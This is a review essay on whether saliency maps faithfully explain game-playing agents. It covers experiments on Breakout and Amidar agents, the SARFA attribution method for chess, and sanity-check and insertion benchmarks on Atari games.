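The first case is the claim that Breakout agents learn to aim at tunnels, which Greydanus and colleagues had linked to a bright patch in the critic's map. Atrey and colleagues trained their own agent with A2C, a common actor-critic algorithm, for 40 million iterations. They took a frame in which the gap in the wall was bright in the saliency map and mirrored the wall from left to right. If the brightness came from the agent's interest in tunnels, a similar patch should have appeared on the tunnel in its new place, but none did. They then mirrored the ball and paddle along with the wall, so that everything kept its relative position,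 and the original pattern did not reappear.

They also slid the wall sideways a few pixels at a time. On the saliency map, the tunnel became dimmer as the wall moved left and brighter as it moved right. The paddle was on the right in these frames, which might have explained the difference, so they also moved the ball and paddle to the far left. The pattern still depended on location. They conclude that location confounds the link between tunnels and saliency, meaning that the place on the screen affects both.

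The evidence consists of pictures. Atrey and colleagues do not report a measured brightness for the tunnel in this case or the number of frames they tried, and the evidence for the original reading has the same limits. Their evidence is still better, because it tested a prediction based on that reading, made before anyone had seen the map for the mirrored frame, and the prediction failed.

It is less obvious what exactly failed. The test assumed that a fixed network should have the same saliency for a tunnel anywhere, but nothing in the standard network design ensures this. The network's filters can detect the edge of a gap equally well in any position, but the next layer has a separate weight for each cell of the final 7-by-7 grids, and training sets those weights using the boards the agent has encountered. If nearly all its tunnels were in one place, the network may have learned that a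 gap there is worth many points and learned little about gaps elsewhere. In that case, even a perfectly accurate saliency map would respond differently to tunnels in different places.

So the lopsided map is good evidence against the general claim that the agent responds to tunnels as such. It is not evidence that the map is inaccurate, since the network may in fact treat two tunnels differently.

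The saliency map also does not show whether the agent aims the ball at the tunnel. Brightness is a poor guide to which action the agent prefers, so the agent might steer the ball equally well to a bright tunnel and a dim one. Testing this requires tracking where the ball goes, but Atrey and colleagues measured only saliency in this case.

Foley and colleagues had already tested whether agents had learned to exploit tunnels, by watching where the ball went. For each brick in turn, they removed all the other bricks in its column, leaving a tunnel one brick short of completion. They gave the agent one life and the equivalent of four minutes of play to hit the remaining brick, and repeated each test 30 times. An agent that had learned to exploit tunnels should have finished any of them quickly, but the median time ranged from 17 steps for some bricks to 400 for others. They describe their agents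 as "only good at making one specific tunnel". Whatever the board looked like, an agent trained for 10 million steps tended to send the ball to the right side, and one trained for 50 million steps tended to send it to the centre column.

Tosch and colleagues report the same kind of test, also on an agent trained for 50 million steps. The agent cleared one central column very quickly, and an adjacent column and some bricks at the upper left more slowly. Clearing times were about the same for all the other bricks.

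The boards in these tests were unusual, so an agent that aims at tunnels in ordinary play might still have failed on them. Another test makes this less likely, because unfamiliarity alone did not seem to stop the agents from playing. Foley and colleagues launched the ball at angles the agents had probably never met, and the agents coped with most of them. They failed with horizontal launches, where the ball bounces from side to side forever, and sometimes got stuck hitting a vertical ball straight up from the middle of the paddle.

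Older work also fits the idea of a favourite tunnel. In *Graying the black box*, Zahavy, Ben-Zrihem and Mannor (2016) grouped the internal states of a Breakout agent and found groups in which it was carving a tunnel on the left. Once the agent entered those groups, it stayed there until it finished the tunnel. The bright patch that Greydanus and colleagues saw was also at the far left. If an agent always digs on the left, researchers have to move the tunnel to find out whether it has a general idea of tunnels.

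However, the saliency test and the ball test used different agents. Foley and colleagues trained theirs with PPO, a different algorithm, and did not publish saliency maps for them. Their results make it plausible that a lopsided map matches a lopsided skill, but showing this would require running both tests on the same agent.

### Changing the score in Amidar

In Amidar, the player and five enemies move along a grid of tracks, and the player earns points for covering each stretch for the first time. The player's character is almost always bright in the saliency maps. Atrey and colleagues were surprised that the displayed score was often just as bright.

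There are sensible explanations for that too. The agent might have learned that a rising score goes with reward, or it might be using the score to track where it is in the game. Amidar runs the same way each time, so an agent that follows the same path each game will have the same score at the same point, and could use the score to choose its next move. Atrey and colleagues combined these explanations into the claim that the agent uses the score as a guide to the board and therefore follows similar paths from game to game.

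They tested it by changing the displayed score in four ways. For each change, they recorded the agent's reward and the average saliency in a 25-by-15-pixel box over the score during the first 1,000 steps of play, averaged over 50 runs. The table below gives the correlations between the reward's difference from normal play and the saliency's difference from normal play.

| Change | What the display showed | Correlation, object maps | p-value |
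|---|---|---|---|
| Intermittent reset | Back to 0 every 5 to 20 steps | 0.274 | below 0.001 |
| Random | A new number from 1 to 200 every 5 to 20 steps | 0.142 | below 0.001 |
| Fixed | One number from 0 to 200 throughout | 0.041 | 0.20 |
| Counting down | 3,000 at first, then 1 to 20 less at each step | 0.119 | below 0.001 |

The changes lowered the agent's reward by varying amounts, mostly because it died early, but the saliency of the score hardly differed from normal. Atrey and colleagues conclude that the same saliency map is compatible with both good and bad play.

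For example, suppose that the action score for left minus the score for right is 3x − 1.5, where x is the brightness of some part of the display. The difference is −0.9 when x is 0.2, so the agent goes right, and +0.9 when x is 0.8, so it goes left. The gradient is 3 in both cases, so a gradient map would be identical for two opposite moves. Blur maps and object maps can change with the digits, but averaging over the whole box removes much of that variation.

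Atrey and colleagues write that all but one of the correlations are statistically insignificant, but in their table all but one are significant. This discrepancy hardly weakens their argument, because the correlations are weak. Even for the largest, 0.274, one difference accounts for about 7.5% of the variation in the other. The p-values are probably too small as well, since neighbouring steps of a game resemble each other and are not independent observations. When an agent died before step 1,000, Atrey and colleagues froze its reward and set its saliency to zero, which could produce some correlation by itself.

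Other maps gave a similar result. The correlations were between −0.10 and −0.02 for blur maps and between 0.26 and 0.29 for gradient maps, with no figure for the intermittent reset.

The map highlighted the score, and changing the score did affect how the agent fared, so a viewer could correctly conclude that the network's output depends on the score display. But the map did not show how the network uses the number or which numbers would cause trouble. The score could also matter more to the critic than to the choice of move, as it does in some other Atari games.

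The drop in reward also doesn't confirm that the agent navigates by the score. The agent has never seen a score display that reads 3,000 at the start of a game or returns to 0 in the middle, and agents can fail in unfamiliar states for reasons that have little to do with what the experimenter changed. In *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018) started a trained agent in the same game in its usual position, but with one stretch of track already filled in. Its reward fell by an order of magnitude, even though the level was, if anything, slightly closer to completion.

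Witty and colleagues distinguish three kinds of state: those an agent normally visits, those it could reach but doesn't, and those it could never reach under the rules. Editing the state can easily produce the third kind. Unlike a blurred picture, the resulting picture comes from the game's own drawing routine, but it may still be far from anything in training. Experimenters therefore need comparison edits that are equally unfamiliar but leave the feature in question unchanged. The four score changes partly meet this need because they disturb the same display in different ways. Atrey and colleagues identify the changes that put the numbers out of order as the ones that degraded performance, which suggests that the sequence of scores matters and not just their unfamiliarity.

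### Near and distant enemies

In the third case, Atrey and colleagues watched saliency videos of Amidar, in which enemies close to the player seemed brighter than distant ones. A natural reading is that the agent has learned to spot nearby enemies and so avoids running into them.

They first checked the impression against 1,000 frames from one episode, recording each enemy's distance from the player and its saliency in the object map. Then they moved salient enemies closer to or further from the player and measured the saliency again. A negative correlation between distance and saliency means that an enemy is more salient when it is nearer the player.

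| Enemy | Correlation in normal play | p-value | Correlation after moving the enemy | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.036 | 0.26 | −0.001 | 0.97 |
| 2 | −0.298 | 0.35 | 0.039 | 0.68 |
| 3 | 0.119 | below 0.001 | −0.022 | 0.79 |
| 4 | −0.275 | below 0.001 | −0.028 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 0.047 | 0.13 | −0.063 | 0.47 |

In normal play, distance and saliency have small but statistically significant correlations for enemies 3 and 4, although Atrey and colleagues write that there is clearly no correlation. Enemy 4 was brighter when near, and enemy 3 was brighter when far away. The correlation reported for enemy 2, −0.298, is probably a misprint for −0.0298. Over 1,000 frames, a correlation of −0.298 could not have the reported p-value of 0.35, but −0.0298 would have almost exactly that p-value.

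With object maps, then, the impression that enemies look brighter when near holds for one of the five enemies. With blur maps, all five were significantly brighter when near, with correlations between distance and brightness of −0.19 to −0.32. Gradient maps showed the same tendency more weakly, and it was significant for four of the five. The impression therefore has some basis, though distance accounts for only about 4% to 10% of the variation in brightness in the blur maps. The frames also all come from one game, so the p-values again overstate the certainty.

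The more important question is whether distance causes the brightness. When Atrey and colleagues moved the enemies, the object maps showed no significant effect for any of them. For enemy 4, this is decent evidence that distance doesn't cause the brightness. The correlations and p-values imply that enemies 2 to 5 each had between 110 and 150 measurements in this part of the experiment. With that many, a correlation of −0.275 would probably have been detected, but one as weak as 0.119 can't be ruled out.

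Blur maps again had one exception, enemy 1, which had the most measurements and was brighter when the experimenters moved it closer (correlation −0.126, p = 0.01). With five enemies tested, one result of that size is only weak evidence of an effect. The corresponding results for gradient maps do not help, because the paper reports zero for every slope, correlation and p-value, and a correlation of zero cannot have a p-value of zero.

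If nearer enemies look brighter on the saliency map in ordinary play, but not when the experimenter moves them, the correlation probably has some cause other than distance. In Amidar the player and the enemies move around the same grid throughout the game, so an enemy's distance varies with the time in the game, the part of the board and the number of tracks left to cover. Any of these could affect the network's outputs and make a near enemy look brighter.

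Again, the test concerned brightness, while the claim was partly about avoiding collisions. Tosch and colleagues tested avoidance more directly by starting another A2C agent with the enemies close to the player. The agent did surprisingly well, but it was using its jump button, which lets the player pass enemies, right away. Without the jump, it died quickly unless the enemies followed the fixed routes from training. Tosch and colleagues suggest that the agents had memorised the enemies' usual paths and had not necessarily learned to avoid enemies.

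If the agent in the saliency experiment had also relied on a memorised schedule, that would explain two of the results. Such an agent would have little use for an enemy's distance, but it would have to track how far the game had progressed, and it could use the score to do that. This is only a hypothesis, of the kind saliency maps are good for suggesting, and nobody seems to have tested it on a single agent.

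### "Exploratory", and how far the evidence goes

Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are an exploratory tool, not an explanatory one. They mean that a map can suggest a hypothesis about an agent, but a separate experiment has to test it. "Saliency maps alone cannot be reliably used to infer explanations," they write. Their evidence supports this. Three reasonable interpretations that someone could have published with a persuasive picture proved doubtful when checked, and the survey found that such checks were rare.

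In a stronger closing statement, they write that maps "cannot be trusted to reflect causal relationships between semantic concepts and agent behavior". This follows from the case studies if it means that a causal claim needs more support than a map, but not if it means that the maps fail to reflect what the network depends on. None of the three experiments compared a map with the known workings of a network, and in the Amidar score case the bright region did affect the agent's play.

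The experiments are also narrow. They cover two games and one training algorithm, and Atrey and colleagues chose the hypotheses by looking for unusual, interesting or popular patterns, so nobody can estimate from these three cases how often such readings fail in general. Their agents also had no memory, while those of Greydanus and colleagues did, so the mirrored wall tested the popular claim about tunnels on a different kind of agent from the one in the original videos. Atrey and colleagues expect parts of their approach to work for agents with memory, but not repeated changes within one game, because the agent could remember earlier changes.

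No direct replication of the three case studies seems to have appeared by late 2026. The closest follow-up is by Beylier and colleagues, who cite the 7% figure as a reason to combine maps with tests of behaviour. They added up the saliency of each object in Breakout for agents trained with four algorithms. At the end of training, the bricks received about 60% of the total in agents trained with DQN and QR-DQN, which estimate Q-values, and about 20% in agents trained with A2C and PPO. When the bricks' colour was changed, the DQN and QR-DQN agents lost nearly all their reward at some stages of training, while the A2C and PPO agents played about as well as before. Changing the score display or the colour of the wall had no measurable effect on any of the agents.

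These results are more favourable to saliency maps than the tunnel experiment, but they do not contradict it. Beylier and colleagues used the maps to predict which change to the screen would hurt which agents, so their question was what each agent depended on. The tunnel claim was about what an agent was trying to do. Even predictions about dependence need to be tested, since changing the colour of the bricks caused no noticeable loss although the bricks had a 20% share in the maps.

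Other researchers have mostly accepted the criticism or worked around it. Saulières refers readers to Atrey and colleagues for a detailed analysis of saliency maps for agents. *Reward-Conditioned Attention* (Benabdelouahad, Hacini and colleagues, 2026), a study of simulated driving, calls the explanatory status of such maps "contested". It measures how the choice of reward changes an agent's attention weights, which doesn't require deciding whether those weights explain the agent's driving.

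Maier, Bayer and Krauss (2026), in *A Differentiable Atari VCS*, cite the mirrored wall and argue that nobody can verify a saliency map of a trained network, because nobody knows independently how the network reaches its decisions. They therefore rebuilt the Atari console as software that supports gradients. Its memory and screen matched the original emulator's exactly on 64 games. Every step from the joystick to the picture is known, so a researcher can compute a gradient map for the console and compare it with the true mechanism.

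Maier and colleagues have so far shown only that this is feasible, using the path from joystick to screen. The console's logic works in whole bits and has no useful gradients, so they substitute gradients from a smoothed version of it. A saliency method that did well on the console would have passed a test that is impossible with any Atari agent. But the console is a program that people wrote, and the method could still fail on a network whose rules came from training.

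## Chess: highlighting the pieces behind one move

A chess player typically has about 35 legal moves, compared with a handful of actions for an Atari agent, and a piece can matter a great deal to the position without being relevant to the move played. Puri, Verma and colleagues (2019) argue in *Explain Your Move* that the earlier saliency methods fail to distinguish importance to the position from relevance to the move. They propose SARFA (Specific and Relevant Feature Attribution) as a replacement. Their original aim, according to the project's web page, *Specific and Relevant Feature Attribution (SARFA)* (2020), was to understand AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself.

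### The queen that lights up for every move

The main example is a position in which White plays Bb6, moving a bishop to column b, row 6. From there the bishop attacks a black rook on a5 and the black queen on c7, and neither can get away safely. The move works because a white knight on a4 guards b6. The white queen on d1 is not involved.

To score a piece, the experimenters take it off the board and re-evaluate the moves with the chess program Stockfish. Without its queen, White is much worse off whatever it plays, so the Q-value of Bb6 drops sharply. The object method of Iyer and colleagues subtracts the new Q-value from the old one, so it colours the queen strongly. The critic's map of Greydanus and colleagues does too, because the value of the position has also dropped. But, as with the cherry in the object maps, the Q-values of the other moves have dropped about as much, and Bb6 is still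 the best move.

The black pawn on c6 shows a different fault. Removing it doesn't change the value of Bb6 but makes another move, Bb4, more attractive. This changes the policy, so the actor's map highlights the pawn. The plain Q-difference correctly gives the pawn 0.

Wang and colleagues had already drawn separate maps for value and advantage. Puri and colleagues used this distinction to argue that a map of what makes a position good is the wrong one for explaining a move. Such a map has other uses, and Spinnato (2025) draws one deliberately in *Towards Piece-by-Piece Explanations for Chess Positions with SHAP*. Spinnato converts Stockfish's evaluation into a probability that White wins, then uses Shapley values to divide the difference between that probability and 0.5 among the pieces. In one position, a white rook gets 0.56 and a black rook only 0.32, because pawns hem the black one in.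 In another, a white pawn counts in Black's favour because it blocks checkmates that White could otherwise give in several of the positions with pieces removed. A queen should be bright on such a map, but knowing what every piece is worth isn't enough to choose a move.

### How SARFA scores a piece

SARFA needs only the agent's Q-values before and after removing a piece, for the moves that are legal in both positions. Here â is the chosen move, s is the original position and s′ is the position without the piece.

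The first step turns the Q-values into shares with a softmax and measures how much of its share the chosen move loses:

P(s, â) = exp(Q(s, â)) / Σₐ exp(Q(s, a)), and Δp = P(s, â) − P(s′, â).

Puri and colleagues call this *specificity*. If every move loses the same amount, the shares stay the same and Δp is 0.

The second step, *relevance*, leaves out the chosen move and computes shares among the remaining moves only, before and after. It compares the two sets with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another:

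D = Σ P′(a) · ln(P′(a) / P(a)), summed over the moves other than â, and K = 1 / (1 + D).

K is 1 if the other moves keep their relative standing and falls towards 0 as they are reshuffled. The last step takes the harmonic mean, which is low whenever either number is low:

S = 2KΔp / (K + Δp).

Suppose three moves have Q-values of 2, 1 and 0. The chosen move, with a Q-value of 2, has a softmax share of 0.665. The table shows the different effects of removing each of four pieces.

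| Effect of removing the piece | New Q-values | Plain Q-difference | Δp | K | SARFA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three moves lose 3 | −1, −2, −3 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| The chosen move drops to 0 | 0, 1, 0 | 2 | 0.45 | 1 | 0.62 |
| The third move rises to 3 | 2, 1, 3 | 0 | 0.42 | 0.55 | 0.48 |
| Both other moves gain 2 | 2, 3, 2 | 0 | 0.45 | 1 | 0.62 |

The first two rows are the white queen and the knight, and SARFA scores them as its designers intended. The third row resembles the pawn on c6, which they wanted to keep off the map, but the relevance term lowers its score only from 0.59 to 0.48. In the fourth row the term has no effect, because the difference between the other two moves' Q-values stays the same. A softmax depends only on the differences between Q-values, so SARFA cannot distinguish a piece that raises the chosen move's Q-value from one that lowers the Q-values of all the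 other moves equally.

It is also debatable whether such pieces should be dark. In the last two rows, removing the piece would make the agent switch to a different move. Someone who asks "why Bb6 rather than Bb4?" would want to hear about a pawn that makes Bb4 worse. With the relevance term, SARFA's designers chose to explain what makes the move work instead.

The score also depends on the units used for the move values. If the values in the example are in pawns, a piece whose removal lowers the chosen move's value by half a pawn scores 0.21. Chess programs usually use hundredths of a pawn, which turns the values into 200, 100 and 0. The softmax then gives the best move nearly the whole share both before and after the piece is removed, so the same piece scores practically 0.

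Within these limits, the maps change with the move being explained. Puri and colleagues drew a map for each of the three best moves in one position, and a pawn on g7 was bright only in the map for the queen move that protected it.

### Forty players and three experts

Puri and colleagues then tested whether the maps help people. They gave fifteen chess puzzles to forty good club players, with Elo ratings (the standard measure of playing strength) of 1600 to 2000. Each puzzle appeared either without a map or with a map from one of three methods.

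| Map shown | Puzzles solved | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.67% | 77.53 s |
| SARFA | 72.41% | 67.02 s |
| Greydanus and colleagues | 40.84% | 70.95 s |
| Iyer and colleagues | 24.60% | 102.26 s |

The paper's text doesn't match this table. It describes the maps of Iyer and colleagues as marginally better than no map, but in the table, players who saw them solved fewer than half as many puzzles as players with no map, and took longer. According to the introduction, SARFA improved accuracy by nearly 25% and cut time by 31% compared with existing approaches, but neither figure matches any direct comparison in the table.

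If the table is right, SARFA's advantage over no map is 15.7 percentage points. If all forty players attempted all fifteen puzzles and the four conditions were equally common, each percentage would be based on about 150 answers, and the gap would be nearly three standard errors. That is decent evidence, but somewhat weaker than it looks, because answers from the same player or on the same puzzle are not independent.

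Players did worse with the other two kinds of map than with no map, evidently because they followed the colours as hints. A SARFA map always concerns one particular move, here presumably the solution, so a good map partly reveals the answer. The study did not compare these maps with colouring only the piece that has to move, which might have helped players as much or more without explaining anything about how Stockfish found the move.

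For a test without players, three experts rated above 2200 marked the pieces that mattered for the correct move in each of 100 puzzles, and a majority vote settled disagreements. SARFA matched the marks better than the older methods did. Its AUC was 0.92, which means roughly that a randomly chosen marked piece scored higher than a randomly chosen unmarked one 92% of the time. The harmonic mean of specificity and relevance also did better than either measure alone and than other ways of combining them.

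Puri and colleagues then removed a random piece that the experts had left unmarked and, in a separate run, one that SARFA rated unimportant. The AUC stayed at 0.92 both times, which they rightly present as evidence of robustness. But they again measured only agreement with the experts. Checking whether Stockfish still played the same move would have tested the map against the agent.

Both studies measure the maps' usefulness to people rather than their faithfulness to the agent. Experts and Stockfish can agree on which pieces matter because the position largely determines the answer. For example, if a bishop guards the king's only escape square, the checkmate fails without it, whether a person or a machine is playing. SARFA uses no information about the agent except its Q-values, so two programs that reached the same Q-values by entirely different methods would get identical maps.

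### The line of play that the colours omit

Stockfish computes its Q-values very differently from the Atari agents. Puri and colleagues used version 10, which had no neural network. According to *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025), Stockfish scored positions with a formula written by hand until version 12 in 2020. Puri and colleagues also show maps for agents trained by reinforcement learning, including a Go agent, but they used Stockfish for the expert comparison in chess.

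Stockfish chooses moves by search. It plays out sequences of moves, scores the final positions and works backwards, assuming that each side picks what is best for itself. If a move allows two replies, one leading to a position worth +5 and the other to one worth −3, the move is worth −3, because the opponent will choose the second. Alpha-beta pruning skips sequences that can't affect the result. The positions that determine the choice may be several moves ahead of the current board.

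One of the paper's tactical positions shows how much of this a coloured board leaves out. White's queen captures on h7, apparently throwing itself away. The map colours three white pieces:

| Coloured piece | Its part in the line of play |
|---|---|
| Queen | Captures on h7; the black king is forced to take it |
| Rook | Moves to h5 and gives checkmate |
| Bishop | Stays where it is and guards g6, so the king can't escape there |

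The map colours the right pieces, since the checkmate needs all three. But the colours don't show that Black's reply is forced, that the rook moves second, where the rook goes, or that the bishop must stay where it is. Puri and colleagues explain all of this in words, using their knowledge of chess. A strong player can do the same, which may be why the maps helped players rated 1600 and above.

Some of the missing parts could not appear on such a map. The method scores a square by removing the piece on it, so the empty squares h5 and g6 get no score. Nor can the experimenters remove the black king, the target of the whole attack, because a position without a king is illegal. Spinnato meets the same obstacle in a position from a game between Denis Khismatullin and Pavel Eljanov, where the best move is a quiet king move. Puri and colleagues list both limits and a third, that they remove only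 one piece at a time, which brings back the problem of redundant cues. If a second piece had also guarded g6, removing the bishop alone would have changed nothing, and the bishop would have been dark on the map.

In another example, a white pawn on c3 matters because it leaves its square. Black gives up a rook on d4, and the pawn recaptures. Black's bishop can then go to b4 and attack White's queen and rook together, because the pawn no longer guards b4 or blocks the bishop's path to the queen. A single colour on c3 could not show that the pawn is in Black's way now but will be gone after it recaptures.

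### Explanations that follow the moves

Pálsson (2024), in *Explaining Intelligent Game-Playing Agents*, measured how well maps of the current board pick out what happens next. The study used a small relative of AlphaZero that played Breakthrough, a game won by the first player to get a piece across the board. The maps explained the agent's value estimate, so this was not a test of SARFA. Removing the piece that the simple removal method ranked highest cut the agent's wins from 51% to 31% in roughly even positions, the largest drop among the seven methods. But this method was the worst at identifying the piece that would win the game four half-moves later. Two methods that test pieces in combination gave the winning piece far more weight, so part of the failure probably comes from removing one piece at a time and not only from ignoring the future.

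Molinari (2023) took a more direct approach and extended the map in time. The method, *PVCFA*, removes pieces at successive points along a chosen line of moves, and its maps show which pieces take part in the whole sequence. For the queen sacrifice, it would also cover the position after the king captures. One line is still only a small part of a search, which also has to rule out the opponent's other replies.

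Those other replies matter to anyone trying to use an explanation. Cui, Ling and Ng (2026), in *Communicating Chess Strategies in Natural Language*, gave puzzles to o3, a language model from 2025, and measured its estimated chance of winning from the final position. It reached 0.622 with no help and 0.611 with accurate keywords for the ideas in the puzzle, such as "fork". With Stockfish's best moves against up to three replies at each turn, it reached 0.851, close to the engine's own 0.877. A weaker model gained from the keywords, but much more from the moves. Keywords have a similar weakness to coloured squares, since both indicate what is important but leave the player to work out what to do about it.

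They also gave written explanations to thirty students. When the opponent played only the expected replies, explanations by o3 raised the students' score from 0.452 to 0.604, more than human-written explanations did. When the opponent could choose the most awkward of three replies, students scored slightly higher with the human-written explanations than with o3's, 0.531 against 0.513.

In *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, Press and Golubev (2026) assume that nobody can judge a move from the current board alone. They use Stockfish to play on from the best move and from a weaker one, then look for features, such as a restricted piece, that tend to appear after the first but not the second. This comparison also helps explain why one move is better than another, a question SARFA does not address. Fifteen titled players preferred the resulting explanations to a language model's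 direct attempts in 59.9% of 232 choices, with a 95% interval of 48.5% to 70.9%. Press and Golubev note that their score for an explanation measures how well its ideas separate good positions from bad ones, "not whether they reproduce the engine's internal reasoning".

AlphaZero, the program that Puri and colleagues first had in mind, also searches, using a neural network to suggest moves and evaluate positions. With the search switched off, it might still consider future moves, since *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024) reports signs of look-ahead inside the network of a similar program, Leela Chess Zero.

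## Pac-Man and other Atari games: do the maps follow the network?

When the bright patch in Breakout failed to move with the tunnel, either the map had misrepresented the network or people had misread an accurate map. Huber, Limmer and André (2022) point out in *Benchmarking Perturbation-Based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* that Atrey and colleagues' experiments cannot distinguish between these possibilities. Agreement with chess experts cannot distinguish between them either. Huber and colleagues therefore used two tests that do not depend on whether a map looks right, both taken from research on programs that label photographs.

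### Scrambling the weights

If a map describes what a network has learned, erasing that learning should change the map. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) turned this idea into a test. They draw a map for the trained network, replace the weights of its output layer with random numbers, and draw the map again. Then they randomise the next layer down, and continue until every layer is random. At each stage they measure how similar the new map is to the original, for example by correlating the pixels' ranks in the two maps.

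Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed the test because their maps changed with the weights. Guided Backpropagation, a variant that sets negative gradients to zero at each ReLU during the backward pass, gave almost the same map for a random network as for a trained one. Its maps resemble the output of an edge detector, a program that traces the outlines in a photograph without using a network.

The integrated gradients map still showed a recognisable outline of a bird after several groups of layers had been randomised, although its pattern of positive and negative scores broke down almost at once. The outline survives because the method multiplies each gradient by the pixel's difference from the baseline, and that difference doesn't depend on the weights. If an Atari game has a black background and the baseline is also black, even an untrained network's map would probably show the shapes of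 the ball, paddle and bricks.

Failing this test casts serious doubt on a method, but passing it is little evidence that the method's maps are correct. A program that drew a perfect map and then turned it upside down would produce wrong maps and still pass, because the maps would change with the weights.

Whether a method fails the test also depends on the pictures. If a photograph contains a single object, the maps of a trained and an untrained network may both highlight it because there is nothing else to highlight. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used pictures with several objects, only one of which determined the correct label. Guided Backpropagation passed on these pictures, because only the trained network's map picked out that object. Results from photographs therefore may not apply to game screens.

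### Uncovering the frame

The other test, called insertion, checks how a map ranks the pixels. Petsiuk and colleagues introduced it for photographs in 2018. The experimenter hides the whole picture, uncovers the pixels from most to least salient, and records the network's output at each step. If the highest-ranked pixels are the ones that matter, the output should recover quickly.

The score is the area under the resulting curve. Suppose a frame has four patches and the full frame gives an output of 10. With one map's order the output goes 0, 7, 9, 10, 10, and with another's it goes 0, 1, 2, 3, 10. If the curve has width 1, the areas are 7.75 and 2.75, so the first map scores better.

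Applying this test to an agent requires choosing what to hide the frame with and which output to measure. The first choice matters because the network also responds to whatever covers the frame. Huber and colleagues used black in one version and random noise in another. They measured both the Q-value of the chosen action and its advantage, which they estimated by subtracting the unweighted average of all the Q-values from that action's Q-value. They intended the Q-value to test a map of how good the situation is, and the advantage to test a map of why the agent prefers this action.

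### Five methods, four games

Huber and colleagues trained DQN agents on Ms. Pac-Man (which they call Pac-Man), Space Invaders, Frostbite and Breakout, and tested the maps on 1,000 states from each game. They compared five perturbation methods:

- *Occlusion* is Zeiler and Fergus's method of covering one square at a time, here applied to the chosen action's Q-value.
- *Noise Sensitivity* is the blur method of Greydanus and colleagues.
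- *SARFA*, the method from the chess study, measures effects specific to the chosen action.
- *RISE* hides random parts of the frame many times over and gives a high score to pixels that tend to be visible when the Q-value is high.
- *LIME* divides the frame into regions of similar pixels, deletes random combinations of them, and fits a simple linear formula that predicts the Q-value from the regions that remain.

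In the randomisation test, most of the maps changed substantially. LIME's maps stayed similar by one measure, which compares edge directions. Huber and colleagues think this is because LIME used the same regions for the trained and scrambled networks, so the borders between regions were in the same places.

The blur method had a more serious problem, because its maps changed little when the output layer's weights were randomized, even though this layer produces the Q-values. Replacing the blur with black circles made hardly any difference, but switching to the occlusion method's formula, which uses only the chosen action, made the maps depend much more strongly on the weights.

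The original formula adds up the squared changes in the outputs for all actions. Each output is a weighted sum of the 512 units in the layer below, so a spot that strongly disturbs those units will usually change several outputs, whatever the weights. The total can therefore stay large at the same spots after the output layer is randomized. This probably explains much of the result, and it fits Huber and colleagues' explanation that the formula measures a general disturbance rather than an effect on the chosen action.

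However, their fix both drops the other actions and stops squaring the change, so the new formula also distinguishes a spot that raises the Q-value from one that lowers it. Adebayo and colleagues had found that the signs of the scores can break down while their sizes stay recognisable, so some of the improvement may come from keeping the sign. Squaring the change in the chosen action's Q-value, while still ignoring the other actions, would show how much.

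### No map won every test

The insertion results for Pac-Man show how much the scores depend on the version of the test. The table gives the average area under the curve, where higher is supposed to be better. The LIME row is for one of the three versions of LIME tested. Huber and colleagues added the last two rows after seeing the other results.

| Map | Q-value, black | Advantage, black | Q-value, noise | Advantage, noise |
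|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion, black squares | 3.08 | 1.23 | 0.54 | −0.52 |
| Noise Sensitivity | 0.66 | 0.15 | 0.75 | −0.03 |
| SARFA, black circles | 0.83 | 1.70 | 0.76 | −0.74 |
| RISE | 1.01 | 0.21 | 1.10 | −0.01 |
| LIME | 2.47 | 0.67 | 0.62 | −0.36 |
| Random map | 0.53 | 0.06 | 0.85 | −0.22 |
| Occlusion, grey squares | 0.32 | −0.13 | 2.98 | 0.44 |
| SARFA, blurred circles | 0.62 | 0.23 | 1.00 | 1.12 |

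Occlusion with black squares did very well when the test hid the frame with black, but worse than a random map when the test used noise. Grey squares reversed this, although the agent and the method were the same and only the colour of the squares differed. Huber and colleagues had hoped that blurring would make a map less dependent on such choices, but blurred maps also did better in the noise version of the test than in the black one.

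When noise and the advantage were used, a random map had the highest score in two games. It scored 0.40 in Frostbite and 0.89 in Space Invaders, while the best of the original methods scored 0.38 and 0.87. These gaps are too small to show that random maps are better, because the scores vary a lot from state to state. The standard error of an average is about 0.04 in Frostbite and 0.13 in Space Invaders, even if the 1,000 states are independent. None of the methods was detectably better than chance, and SARFA was clearly worse in Frostbite, where it scored 0.20.

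The extra versions again scored higher. In Frostbite, grey occlusion reached 0.66 and blurred SARFA 0.73, both well above the random map. In Space Invaders, they reached 1.04 and 1.02, but this lead could still be due to chance.

The high scores also need careful interpretation. Huber and colleagues divided each Q-value by that of the full frame, so every Q-value curve ends at 1. A curve that never exceeded 1 would have an area of at most 1, yet black occlusion scored 3.08 in Pac-Man and 5.65 in Frostbite. For many of the partly hidden frames, the agent's estimate of future reward must have been several times its estimate for the full frame. In Pac-Man, a few states with very small Q-values could account for some of this, since dividing by a very small Q-value gives a large result.

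One likely cause is that the insertion test rewards a map for giving a low rank to things that lower the Q-value. If a ghost lowers the Q-value, covering it raises the Q-value, so occlusion ranks the ghost near the bottom. The test then uncovers the ghost late, which keeps the curve high. The blur method squares the change, so it would rank the same ghost near the top and score lower, even though a person asking what the agent depends on would surely want the ghost on the map. This may partly explain why the blur method did little better than a random map in the black versions for Pac-Man.

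### The score display again

Some patterns held across games. When the frame was hidden with black, SARFA had the highest advantage score in every game except Breakout, where a version of LIME scored highest. Occlusion, which covers small squares of the frame, scored best on the Q-value in Pac-Man and Frostbite when the frame was hidden with black, and in every game except Breakout when it was hidden with noise, provided the squares were grey. These results partly reflect how the methods work, since SARFA and the advantage both depend on differences between actions, while occlusion and the Q-value test both measure the Q-value itself.

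The difference was visible in the Pac-Man maps, where the other methods often highlighted the displayed score but none of the SARFA maps that Huber and colleagues looked at did. They reason that the score is a good indicator of how well the game is going, but that under the rules a player doesn't need it to choose a move.

This reading is sensible, but it relies on the rules of the game, and an agent may use information that the rules make unnecessary. In Amidar, for example, changing the displayed score lowered the agent's reward. The equivalent test for Pac-Man would be to change the number on the screen and see whether the agent still makes the same moves.

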